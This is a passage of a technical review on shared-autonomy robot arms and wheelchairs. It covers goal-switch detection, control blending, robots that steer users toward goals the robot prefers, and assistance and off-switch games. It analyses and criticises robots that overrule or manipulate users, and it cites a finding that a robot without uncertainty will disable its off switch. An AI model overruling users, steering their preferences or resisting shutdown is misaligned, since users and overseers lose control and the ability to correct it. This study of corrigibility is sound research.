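Unexpected help can also be tiring when the robot is helping with the right object. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people control a pair of robot arms by hand. One group had no help, while in the other two the robot sometimes took over one of the arms. Participants focused on the camera view and missed the on-screen notices, which led to minor struggles for control. In the first task, mental workload averaged 4.3 out of 10 without help and about 6 in both groups with help. Yet the groups with help felt more in control overall, averaging 6.5 and 7.4 compared with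 5.8. Each group had only 10 people, and the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

Users can't always tell from the robot's motion which goal it has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* argues that they therefore have to stay alert for a wrong guess even when the robot has guessed right. It proposes that the robot move in a way that makes its inferred goal obvious. Showing or announcing the goal can also help, but *What Is My Robot Thinking?* found that trust depended on giving information suited to the task, not on showing the robot's whole belief about the goal.

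The evidence from people with motor impairments is more limited. Collier and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to disabled users, who may experience agency differently. They cite a three-week study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied with manual control than with full autonomy, although autonomy took significantly less effort.

*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes people controlling a mobile robot at home through the electrical activity of their muscles. By the last day, they were faster with shared autonomy than without it, with a similar workload. They were sometimes just as fast without it, when they could see the object well and correct the alignment themselves. Using shared autonomy well depended on knowing how the system behaves. The study did not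 measure what happens when users change goals partway through a task.

*Control Without Control* (2026) comes closer to showing how wrong help affects users. It analyses comments from users of two assistive robots, including some people with impairments who used a feeding robot. Users reported less work when the robot adapted to them in the way they expected. When a system couldn't adapt, users made up for it with more effort or attention.

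The risk of the task probably matters as well. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey of 21 people aged 18 to 34, participants gave more priority to keeping their sense of agency when a household task seemed riskier. A pull towards the wrong object may bother someone more when the gripper is holding hot soup than when it is empty.

### Capping the helper's share

The simplest protection is a lower limit on α. With a limit of 0.5, the hand can't move against the user's push if that push is as fast as the helper's pull. The table shows the effect of different limits for the same user, who switches to B after ten pushes towards A.

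| Filter and largest allowed α | Movement of the hand at the first push towards B | Travel lost after the switch, in pushes | Direction of the hand when the user pushes 30° off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0, α up to 0.7 | −0.40 | 10.3 | 9° off |
| Δ = 0, α up to 0.5 | 0 | 7.8 | 15° off |
| Δ = 0, α up to 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.7 | 27° off |
| Δ = 0.1, α up to 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 12° off |

A limit of 0.5 prevents reversal, but a switch still takes the user almost eight pushes because the hand stands still for seven of them. A limit of 0.1, the value used when the particle filter in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* starts helping, makes a switch take far fewer pushes but hardly corrects the user's aim. A filter that allows for a switch does better on both counts. But the table covers only users who never slip after the switch, and the filter with Δ = 0.1 reduces its help the most after a slip.

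Another option is to let the user set α. Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial for this, starting at 0.5. The average α stayed at or near 0.5 in more than half of the 192 trials, and in two thirds of the 192, participants didn't touch the dial during the trial. The researchers suspect that using it took too much attention. A dial can therefore set a general preference, but it is unlikely to help someone who changes their mind mid-reach, especially if the joystick already takes all the movement they can manage.

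### Returning control when user and robot disagree

Some systems compare the user's command with the helper's and return control to the user when the difference passes a threshold. Song and colleagues say that Demeester's wheelchair and an earlier version of their own system work this way. They object that a large difference may be noise, so the user's command isn't necessarily what the user wants. They also see no theoretical basis for choosing the threshold.

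A rule that returns control after repeated disagreement reduces this problem. If a system with Δ = 0 returns control after two pushes in a row against the helper, the user loses only 1.4 pushes of travel after a switch instead of 10.3. But a user who slips on one push in three will lose the help by accident about every 12 pushes, so this rule has the same trade-off as any other test for a switch.

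The system also has to correct its belief when it returns control. After ten pushes to the left and two to the right, the filter with Δ = 0 still favours A by 256 to 1. If the user then pushes forward, which fits both objects, the disagreement ends and the system resumes helping the user towards A.

Song and colleagues designed their model to avoid a threshold by weighing the uncertainty in the user's command against the uncertainty in its own prediction. The target-jump test shows that this can also fail, because when the model is confident in the wrong goal, it treats a deliberate correction as noise.

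Disagreement between the user and the helper can be dangerous near obstacles. If the user steers left around a vase and the helper steers right, each path is safe, but their average may lead into the vase. Song and colleagues credit Trautman with this objection to blending their steering.

Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021), in *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, let the user's steering change the goal instead of blending motor commands. The user steers a point two metres ahead of a simulated wheelchair, the system shifts that point away from obstacles, and a planner drives towards it. The system doesn't choose from a list of candidate goals, so it has no old goal to keep pursuing, although it averages the point over one second to smooth the motion.

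Twenty students drove through a doorway while trying to follow a line on the floor. With nothing near the doorway, goal blending and command blending performed about equally well. With two pedestrians beside it, command blending treated the sharp turn into the doorway as unsafe and effectively ignored it. Drivers had to back up an average of 2.29 times per run with command blending, compared with 0.12 times with goal blending. Backing up took one button press to reverse and another to continue, so command blending required four to five more presses per run. The disadvantage of goal blending is that the user has to steer fairly often, which assistance is meant to reduce.

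### Weighting help by the entropy of the belief

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, set the helper's share from the whole belief instead of the gap between the top two goals. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the belief, divided by its largest possible value:

Ĥ = −Σ_g b(g) log b(g) / log n

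Ĥ is 1 when all n goals are equally probable and 0 when one is certain. The system uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead and updates the plan as it goes. For each step, it looks for a hand position p that minimises

Ĥ |p − p_user|² + (1 − Ĥ) Σ_g b(g) |p − g|²,

where p_user is the position the user commands and g is the position of a goal. Ignoring speed limits and obstacles, the best p is a weighted average of p_user and the average goal position, with weights Ĥ and 1 − Ĥ. This is blending with α = 1 − Ĥ, applied to positions instead of velocities.

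In the A and B example with Δ = 0.1, this rule gives the helper a share of 0.54 before the switch and 0.12 after the first push to the right, almost the same as Jain and Argall's rule. With Δ = 0, the helper's share after that push is 0.98, which is worse than Jain and Argall's 0.70 because this rule sets no upper limit on the share. Entropy measures only how uncertain the belief is, so the rule doesn't reduce the helper's share when the belief is confident but wrong.

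With more than two goals, the helper can also take most of the control while the belief is evenly split between two of them. Suppose there are six goals and, after a switch, the old and new goals each have a probability of 50%. Jain and Argall's confidence C is then zero, which gives the user full control. But Ĥ is only 0.39, because the other four goals have zero probability, so the helper's share is 0.61 and it pulls the hand towards a point midway between the two goals.

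Genua and colleagues tested their method with 20 people who used a game controller to pick three items from a crowded container in a set order. The method inferred the user's goal from eye-tracker and joystick data. They compared the method with two other predictive controllers, one that weighted goals by distance and one that knew the right goal in advance but helped only near it.

| Method | Time per item (s) | Hand's path (m) | Joystick input | Felt control (1–7) | Effort (1–7) |
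|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy weighting | 4.4 | 0.47 | 19.7 | 5.65 | 1.95 |
| Help near a known goal | 11.2 | 0.84 | 49.8 | 5.80 | 2.95 |
| Weighting by distance | 24.7 | 2.37 | 108.1 | 3.10 | 4.50 |

Entropy weighting was fastest and needed the least input, but people felt no more in control than with help near a known goal. The distance-based method often pulled the hand towards items the user didn't want, and its low rating for control is further evidence that wrong help makes users feel less in control. The researchers had to tune that method because its original paper didn't give the settings. They also didn't test their system without eye tracking or with a different rule for α, so the results don't show how much of the advantage came from entropy.

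The study didn't test a change of goal during a reach. Participants moved on to the next item only after the robot had put the previous one away. Genua and colleagues describe their system as responsive to changes in intent, but its belief update has no switching probability. The system's belief in one goal reached 90% after 2.6 seconds on average, a little over halfway through a typical pick. With six goals, the helper's share is then at least 0.73, so a user who changed their mind after that point would be pulled toward the old goal more strongly than Jain and Argall's rule ever allows.

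## When the robot's help changes the user's goal

The filters described so far give the user the same chance of switching goals whatever the robot does. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues drop that assumption in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017). In their model, a user who sees the arm heading for another object may decide to go along with it, so the robot can cause a goal switch as well as follow one. The robot tries to cause a switch when it has information that another goal is better than the user's. For example, the user may be about to pick something up with an unstable grasp, or to stack a heavy item on a fragile one. A helper that assumes a fixed goal, as hindsight optimization does, would help the user carry out the mistake.

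### A switching probability that depends on the robot

In this model, the probability that the user changes from goal g to another goal g′ depends on the robot's latest motion a:

P(g′ | g, a) = adaptability × P(r = g′ | a)

Here r is the goal the user thinks the robot is pursuing. Adaptability is the probability that the user adopts the robot's goal once they have recognised it. The second factor is there because the user has to guess the robot's goal from its recent movements.

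In the running example, suppose the user wants object A on the left and the robot prefers object B on the right. The table shows the chance that one robot movement makes the user switch to B. The values for how clearly each movement points to B are assumed.

| Robot's movement | User's belief that the robot wants B | Chance of a switch, adaptability 0.25 | Chance of a switch, adaptability 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
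| Left | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Forward | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Right | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

The middle row shows a weakness of the formula. A forward movement fits both objects, so it gives the user no reason to change their mind, yet the model gives an adaptable user a 38% chance of doing so.

The rest of the filter works as before, first allowing for a switch and then weighing the user's input. But the robot doesn't know the user's adaptability, so it estimates adaptability and the goal together. Nikolaidis and colleagues allow five values of adaptability, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, so with two goals the belief consists of ten probabilities.

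Suppose the robot is sure that the user wants A, and thinks the user's adaptability is equally likely to be 0 or 0.75. It moves right, unmistakably towards B. If the user pushes right, the robot's belief in B rises to 55% and the probability that the user is adaptable rises to 64%. If the user pushes left, the belief in B is only 23% and the probability that the user is adaptable falls to 38%. A filter with a constant Δ of 0.1 would put the belief in B at 18% after the push to the right, because it doesn't account for the robot's movement.

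### When the robot insists

In shared autonomy, only the robot's commands move the arm, so a robot rewarded only for reaching the better goal could ignore the joystick. To prevent this, Nikolaidis and colleagues penalize the robot for each step on which its apparent goal differs from the user's. In their experiment, the better goal was worth 11 points, the other goal was worth 10, and the penalty was 0.32 per step.

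The robot thus gains one point by changing the user's goal, which makes up for about three steps of disagreement. If the robot's motion makes its goal obvious, a user with an adaptability of 0.5 yields after two steps on average, and one with an adaptability of 0.25 after four. By this rough calculation, which ignores the model's discount on later rewards, steering the user is worthwhile when adaptability is above about 0.32.

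The robot can learn how adaptable the user is by disagreeing with them for a step or two and watching how they respond. Unlike hindsight optimization, this planner can act to gain information because it plans over future beliefs. Planning this way is feasible here because the problem has only 520 states.

The penalty doesn't guarantee that a stubborn user reaches the goal they want. In simulations, users with an adaptability of 0 still sometimes ended up at the robot's preferred goal. They had happened to move forward at first, and by the time the robot inferred that they were stubborn, the arm was so close to that goal that it kept going.

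### Two bottles on a table

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model with 51 people, who used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table with a robot arm. Participants said which bottle they wanted to pick up first, and the researchers set the robot to treat the other one as the better choice, as if the chosen bottle were too heavy or hard to grasp. Each participant did the task three times with one version of the robot.

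| Version | People | Robot's behaviour | People who went for the robot's bottle at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18 | Always goes for its own choice | 18 |
| Mutual adaptation | 16 | Estimates adaptability, then leads or follows | 12 |
| One-way adaptation | 17 | Always follows the user's goal | 2 |

In the last of the three trials, nine of the 16 people with the mutual-adaptation robot went for the robot's bottle. Only one of the people who changed goals gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour. The team's score with this robot was significantly higher than with one-way adaptation (p = 0.001) and significantly lower than with no adaptation (p < 0.001). The score depends only on which bottle the arm reached, so the no-adaptation robot, which ignored its user, was bound to get the maximum.

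The trust ratings are more informative. The mutual-adaptation robot averaged 3.94 on a five-point scale, significantly higher than the robot that never adapted (p = 0.010). The robot that always followed the user was rated highest, but not significantly higher than the mutual-adaptation robot. Those two groups had 16 and 17 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust.

The ratings may also make mutual adaptation look better than it is. The researchers warned people in both adaptive groups that the robot had "a mind of its own", but apparently didn't warn the third group. The better bottle was also better only in the robot's reward function. Participants had to clear both bottles, so they had little reason to care which went first and lost almost nothing by yielding. People with a strong preference may be less willing to yield and less forgiving.

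### Compliance mistaken for preference

A user who yields to the robot and a user who independently changes their mind both start pushing towards the same new goal. A filter that ignores the robot's influence treats the two alike. This is harmless if the system only needs to know where the user is heading now, but harmful if it also learns what the user likes.

In the bottle study, a system that treated the choices in the last trial as preferences would have wrongly recorded 56% of the mutual-adaptation group as preferring the robot's bottle. By design, everyone in that group had started out wanting the other one. Next time, the system might give the robot's bottle a higher starting probability, help towards it sooner, and record still more choices in its favour.

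The model of Nikolaidis and colleagues makes the opposite mistake. It attributes every switch to the robot, because it has no term for users who change their minds on their own. If someone happens to switch to B just as the robot moves towards it, the model treats the switch as evidence that they are adaptable, and the robot steers them more firmly afterwards. The model has more trouble with a user who agrees with the robot and then changes their mind. While the robot's motion points clearly to B, the model gives a switch from B to A almost no probability, as a filter with Δ = 0 does.

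A designer could model both causes. Suppose the user has a 10% chance of switching to B unprompted, and otherwise yields with an adaptability of 0.5 when the robot clearly heads there. The chance of a switch is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so about 18% of switches would have happened anyway. Watching the user push towards B for longer doesn't change the 18%, because both kinds of user push the same way. To separate the causes, the robot has to compare how often the user switches when it pulls towards B and when it doesn't. The bottle study made this comparison between groups, and 12 of 16 users switched against 2 of 17. To make it for a single user, the robot would have to refrain from pulling some of the time.

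Some users who push towards B haven't changed their goal. In Aronson and Admoni's gaze-only condition, some participants gave up and took the cup the robot had chosen. The adaptability model would classify these people as adaptable, even though the robot had worn them down rather than persuaded them. The difference might show if the robot stopped steering the arm, since someone who only gave up may steer back towards A. People who find the joystick tiring are also likely to look adaptable, because they can't easily make the pushes needed to resist the robot. The robot would then steer the people with the weakest inputs the most. Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited participants from the local community and did not test this.

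Preferences can also change because the user is still learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a person who repeatedly tells a robot which of several options to choose and finds out only afterwards how good each choice was. A robot that assumes fixed preferences will mistake an early, poorly informed choice for a lasting preference. In the paper's analysis, a robot that models and influences how the person learns can help the pair do better than the person would alone. This supports allowing the robot some influence, but the benefit depends on the robot having the right model of how people learn.

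### Influencing people who may not change

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) considers a person and a robot reaching for objects on the same table. Each controls their own arm, so this isn't shared autonomy, but the person's goal again depends on the robot's actions. If the robot reaches for a bottle first, the person may take a mug instead.

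The SLIDE method first trains a neural network to predict the person's next movements from the robot's plan. The robot then learns in simulation to reach an object without a collision, even if the person makes the worst move within a plausible range set by that prediction. The robot can therefore use its influence on the person, but only while it can still avoid a collision if the person doesn't respond as predicted.

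The researchers ran 1,000 simulated trials with a person who avoids the type of object the robot seems to want. The robot reached its object in 1.9 seconds on average with SLIDE, compared with 2.5 seconds with a version whose predictions ignored the robot's plan. Collision rates were similar, at 1.9% and 1.5%. Around the moments when the simulated person changed goal, SLIDE's error in predicting where the person's hand would end up was 25% smaller. These results support making the switching probability depend on the robot, although the researchers had programmed the person to respond to it.

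In their 2025 paper on changing goals in the kitchen, Ghose and colleagues criticise this line of work for assuming that people are uncertain and receptive to influence, which they consider impractical when people are confident about what they want. They add that such methods ignore what the person did before the change and don't explicitly model the change itself.

The criticism is only partly fair to SLIDE, because Pandya and colleagues also tested it with a simulated person who never changed goal. The robot first tried to influence this person, then backed off and took a different object. Collisions stayed at 1.8% and the average time rose only to 2.0 seconds. Collisions rose to 3.8% with a person who always went for the object the robot seemed to be aiming for. SLIDE can cope with a stubborn person, at least in simulation, but it has only been trained on an invented rule for how receptive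 people are. The adaptability model includes stubborn users, but it assumes that a user's adaptability stays constant throughout the task, whereas a real user might accept a different grasp but refuse a different drink.

Ghose and colleagues' own robot tries to reveal the person's goal, not to change it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to cooking and a game of hide-and-seek, but assumes that the person keeps one goal throughout. If the robot's steering changed that goal, the robot would treat the person's next action as evidence of what they had wanted from the start.

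### Influence over many encounters

The bottle study lasted three trials, and people may respond differently once they know the robot. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated interaction with 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator. Each person encountered an autonomous car 36 times as it tried to slow them down. At first they tended to yield, but by the end they yielded less often or made more progress despite the car.

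Sagheb and colleagues therefore treat the way a person responds to the robot as a second hidden quantity, which changes more slowly than the person's current strategy. In the bottle study, this would mean tracking how the person's adaptability changes. Robots using this approach maintained their influence across more than 25 encounters better than robots using earlier methods, in studies with 11 and 20 people.

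Their definition of influence requires that the person behaves differently than they otherwise would and that the robot earns a higher reward. The person's benefit matters only if the designer has included it in the robot's reward. For an assistive arm, including that benefit is the most important part of the design.

A robot that keeps its influence over people can make them trust it less and feel less comfortable. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive alongside a simulated autonomous car that repeatedly merged into their lane. One version behaved predictably and let people through, one kept them unsure whether it would yield, and one switched between the two. On a seven-point scale, median trust was 5 for the predictable version, 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for the switching one. The switching version held people back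 about as well as the unpredictable one, but people felt less comfortable with it than with the predictable one.

This result is worse for trust than the bottle study's, probably because the car competed with the driver for space, while the robot arm gave in to users who insisted. But drivers exploited the predictable car more as they got to know it. Similarly, a user who learns that the arm always gives in after three pushes might insist every time, which would make the arm's resistance useless as a warning about a bad grasp.

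### Better grasps and different drinks

The case for steering is strongest when the robot is working toward the result the user wants and has better information about how to get it. When a grasp is unstable, the user still wants the cup and the robot changes only the target, so few users would object to help that keeps them from dropping it. Even in the bottle study, the disagreement was about which bottle to clear first.

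A robot's help can also change a user's goal without steering the user toward a new one. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) considers a robot that does one of the user's tasks, which frees the user to start something more valuable. The paper proves that a robot that anticipates this change achieves at least as much joint value as one that plans for the goals in its recorded data. This is almost true by definition, since a planner with the right model can't do worse than one with the wrong model. But it means that a robot trained on recordings of people working alone may plan for goals they would no longer have once it helps them.

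The first argument against steering is that the robot may be wrong about which goal is better. The adaptability model assumes the robot knows, and it doesn't distinguish between steering a user away from a grasp that will slip and steering them toward a drink the designer considers healthier. In both cases, one option is worth 11 and the other 10. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that when a robot's model of a person is wrong, it is sometimes better for the robot to defer, and offers a method for deciding when.

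People also value control for its own sake. Collier and colleagues cite a study in which users who could customise the helper's share of control chose suboptimal settings, even after trying the optimal one. Collier and colleagues also warn that people may misuse or abandon a device that makes them feel they have lost control. Even unintended resistance from the robot can put users off. In the study for *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, eight of the 12 participants ranked SAPS last, and users complained that it "often resisted their inputs".

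A robot can avoid some of this conflict by making its intentions clear. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a system that blends the user's commands with the robot's and also conveys the robot's intent through physical guidance. The researchers compared it with blending alone and with no help, including in trials where users changed goals partway. Knowing where the robot is heading makes it easier for users to resist, but doesn't tell them why the robot disagrees. An arm that warned "this grasp will slip" would give the user a reason, and the user could still overrule it. Nikolaidis and colleagues didn't test a robot that told people which bottle was better, so we can't tell from their study how many of the 12 people who switched would have done so for a good reason.

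## The same problem as an assistance game

The robot in the bottle study knew which bottle was worth more, and the user had to adapt to the robot's choice. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes this kind of situation as a game in which both players get the same reward, but only the robot knows the rewards at the start. An assistive arm is usually in the opposite position, because only the user knows which object they want. The formal model for that case is called an assistance game.

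### A reward that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot. At each step both see the state s, the human chooses an action a_H, the robot chooses an action a_R, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The parameter θ stands for what the human wants and stays the same throughout the game. The human knows θ from the start, but the robot knows only how probable each value is, so it has to learn about θ from the human's actions while it helps.

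Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. A shared-autonomy system keeps the same kind of belief.

Because both players benefit when the robot understands the human's goal, the human may do something slightly worse now to inform the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, but if the person does that here, the robot will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

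### Hidden goals

Models of helpers that must infer a person's goal predate the assistance game. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced the hidden-goal Markov decision process, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) analysed it at length in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In this model, the person picks a goal at the start of an episode and keeps it throughout. The person and assistant take turns, and the assistant sees every action but not the goal. The person's actions follow fixed probabilities for each state and goal, so the person is in effect part of the environment and cannot choose to teach the assistant.

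Finding the best help is PSPACE-complete here too, even when every action has a predictable result. The proof turns a logical formula into an assistance problem in which the person acts at random, revealing nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues regard such cases as unrealistic, since people usually reveal their goal by heading for it.

Their limit on what a greedy rule can lose applies to a restricted version of the problem, where the assistant offers to help with one particular action before each action the person takes. The person accepts if the action suits their goal, and an unwanted offer carries no penalty. The greedy rule keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done, and offers the action that suits the goals with the highest total probability. Each refusal at least halves the total starting probability of the goals still on the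 list. A person whose goal has starting probability p therefore refuses at most log₂(1/p) offers, and the average number of refusals is at most the entropy of the starting distribution. With four equally probable goals, the assistant makes at most two wrong offers, however long the task.

This guarantee doesn't carry over to a robot arm, where wrong help can push the hand away from the user's object. It also depends on the goal staying fixed. The greedy rule removes goals from the list permanently, so if a user starts towards object A and then switches to B, B may already be off the list. If the assistant knew when each switch happened, it could start a new list and make at most two more wrong offers per switch, but switches are hard to detect.

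### Shared autonomy, part by part

Shared autonomy fits the definition of an assistance game closely.

| Assistance game | Shared autonomy |
|---|---|
| State s | Position of the robot's hand |
| Parameter θ | The user's goal |
| Human's action | Joystick input u |
| Robot's action | Motion a that the arm executes |
| Shared reward | Minus the cost C_g(x, u, a) |
| Robot's belief about θ | Belief over the candidate goals |
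| Robot's strategy | Hindsight optimization, as an approximation |

The reward in the game may depend on both players' actions, so it can include the penalty that Javdani and colleagues put on departing from the user's command. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) lists Javdani and colleagues' work among the small assistance games already studied.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares hindsight optimization with a simpler approximation, where the robot picks a goal at random according to its belief and follows the best plan for it. When the quickest plan for the most likely goal would have made another likely goal unreachable, hindsight optimization kept both within reach. In the one problem where the robot's belief was wrong, hindsight optimization failed, but picking a goal at random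 sometimes helped. The belief is wrong in the same way when it still favours the old goal after the user has switched to a new one.

The mapping leaves out three features of the assistance game. The human in the game can teach the robot, but Javdani and colleagues model a user who ignores it. The robot in the game can ask or probe because it plans over its future beliefs, whereas their planner gives no value to asking. The standard game also keeps the parameter, here the user's goal, fixed, while some shared-autonomy systems let it change.

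### Users who teach

A user model that leaves out teaching can make a robot impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks. Two blocks are stacked, and the person wants either shape X or shape Y. The next block has to go beside the stack for X, but it can go beside the stack or on top for Y.

Suppose the robot assumes that the person acts as if alone and never makes mistakes. It expects someone who wants X to put the block beside the stack every time, and someone who wants Y to do so half the time. Seeing a block placed beside the stack therefore only doubles the odds of X. If the robot's belief in Y starts above 2/3, the odds of X start below 1 to 2, so Y is still more likely after the doubling, and the robot completes Y by putting the last block on top. If the person instead puts their block on top of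 the stack, that also leads to Y, so they can't get X either way.

The robot can avoid this problem by assuming that the person knows it is watching. Someone who wants Y then has a reason to put the block on top, because that makes the goal clear. A robot that expects this will take a block placed beside the stack as a sign that the person wants X. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that for a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning is enough to find the best pair of strategies, and the robot learns the goal in a single step. In those games, it is therefore correct for the robot to plan as if it will know the goal after one step.

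A user who has just switched goals is in a similar position to the person who wants X, because the robot already assigns a high probability to a different goal. A joystick user can usually keep pushing toward the new goal until the robot's estimate changes. That doesn't work when both goals require the same push, as when one bottle stands directly behind another.

A robot may wrongly expect the person to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that takes actions literally and works with a teaching human does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching from a human who doesn't teach. This favours the literal robot when the designer is unsure whether the person will teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching responds more strongly to the person's actions, which gives the person more control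 even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate.

Joystick users seem to adapt their inputs to the robot. Fontaine and Nikolaidis saw inputs spike when people wanted to correct the arm. A filter that uses the cosine as Q ignores these spikes, since hard and gentle pushes in the same direction have the same cosine. Counting the force of a push as evidence would be a simple way to let users teach the robot, although some people can't vary how hard they push.

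### When a robot gains from being corrected

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used an assistance game in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Acting is worth U to the person, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot doesn't know U, which may be negative.

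If the person always decides correctly, the robot never loses by letting them decide, and it gains if U could be either positive or negative. The gain shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain of U. A completely certain robot will defer only to a person who never makes mistakes.

The A and B example gives a small version of this game. Suppose carrying the hand to A is worth 1 if the user wants A and −1 if they want B, and that the user makes the wrong decision with probability ε. If the robot's belief in A is b, going ahead is worth b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1 on average. Letting the user decide is worth b(1 − ε) − (1 − b)ε = b − ε. The robot therefore gains from deferring only when

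1 − b > ε,

that is, when it is more likely to be wrong about the goal than the user is to slip.

After ten pushes towards A, the filter with Δ = 0 gives B a probability of about 0.1%. The robot should then overrule a user who slips more than once in a thousand decisions, so it treats a real change of mind as noise. With Δ = 0.1, the probability of B before the next push is 18%, and with two goals it never falls below 10%. The robot therefore always gains from deferring to a user who slips at most one time in ten, but it still overrules a single contrary push from a user who slips one time in three.

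In the off-switch game, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. A robot with too little uncertainty is hard to correct, and one with too much is ineffective. Choosing Δ involves the same trade-off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, when the person has limited rationality, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch.

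The condition 1 − b > ε is a problem for assistive robots because it doesn't distinguish poor judgement from a poor interface. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of justified overruling, in which a driverless car takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. But a tremor or an unreliable sip-and-puff device also raises the ε that the robot measures. A robot that followed the rule literally would defer least to the people with the noisiest devices, however clear they were about what they wanted. These users need a more reliable way to stop the robot, such as a separate switch or a request for confirmation.

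The analogy with the off switch is limited. The game has one decision, while a joystick user can push again, and enough pushes will overcome even the filter with Δ = 0. The robot in the game can also shut the person out completely, whereas a blending helper with a capped share can only outweigh them. Finally, pressing the off switch shows that the robot was wrong about a value that never changed, whereas a user's switch from A to B makes the old evidence out of date without showing that the robot was wrong about A.

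### Whose goal counts when it changes

Once θ can change, it's no longer obvious what the shared reward is. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, address this with the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Its transition function,

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

gives the probability of the next state and of the person's next θ, and both may depend on the machine's action a. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good by one and bad by another. The model doesn't settle which θ should judge each event. That is a choice the designer has to make.

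Suppose the user of a wheelchair-mounted arm wants tea, which is six moves away, and juice is two moves away. Each move costs 1, and getting the drink the user wants is worth 10. If the arm moves towards the juice, the user starts to want juice instead after one move. The table compares four of the possible answers. The last column shows what the robot would do if the user switched to juice after one move without the robot's influence.

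| Goal used to judge the outcome | Value of helping towards the tea | Value of steering to the juice | Response to an unprompted switch to juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's initial goal | 4 | −2 | Carries on to the tea |
| The goal at each moment | 4 | 8 | Follows the user to the juice |
| The user's final goal | 4 | 8 | Follows the user to the juice |
| The goal the user would have had without the robot | 4 | −2 | Follows the user to the juice |

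Judging the robot by the user's initial goal protects the user from being steered, but it also holds them to a choice they have dropped, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. The filter with Δ = 0 can have the same effect by accident because it doesn't detect the switch, whereas a robot designed to serve the initial goal would detect the switch and keep pursuing the initial goal anyway.

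Judging the robot by the user's present or final goal gives it a reason to change what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues say a policy influences a person if θ develops differently than it would with a machine that does nothing, and an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person. They prove, for a simple class of cases, that judging by the goal at each moment always creates this incentive when the planner looks far enough ahead and the person's changed preferences are easier to satisfy. A short planning horizon doesn't reliably prevent this, and here steering the user improves the robot's score within a single reach.

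This result affects the choice of planner. The consistent version of hindsight optimization allows for future switches and adds up costs under whatever goal the user has at each moment. As long as the switching probability doesn't depend on the robot, the planner can't lower its total cost by steering the user. But in the model of Nikolaidis and colleagues, that probability depends on the robot's motion, so the same planner would steer the user to the juice. The cruder planner assumes that the present goal will last, so it can't plan to change it, although its motion may still do so by accident. A planner that models goal changes more accurately therefore needs an objective that doesn't reward steering.

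Judging by the goal the user would have had without the robot gives sensible answers in all three columns, but it requires knowing what would have happened. This standard can also be unfair for assistive devices. Some of the Jaco users whom Herlant and colleagues interviewed often gave up on tasks that took too many movements. If a user would have settled for juice because the tea was too tiring to reach, this standard would treat helping them get the tea as helping them get the wrong drink.

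Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter test, unambiguous desirability. The robot's policy must score at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. If the robot does nothing and the user takes nine moves to reach the tea, the result is worth 1 to someone who wants tea and −9 to someone who wants juice. Help towards the tea is worth 4 and −6, so it passes. Steering to the juice is worth −2 to someone who wants tea, so it fails. The test works here because the help only speeds up what the user would have done anyway. In other cases, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

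Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. They note that people still help one another acceptably without a general answer.

### Solving larger games

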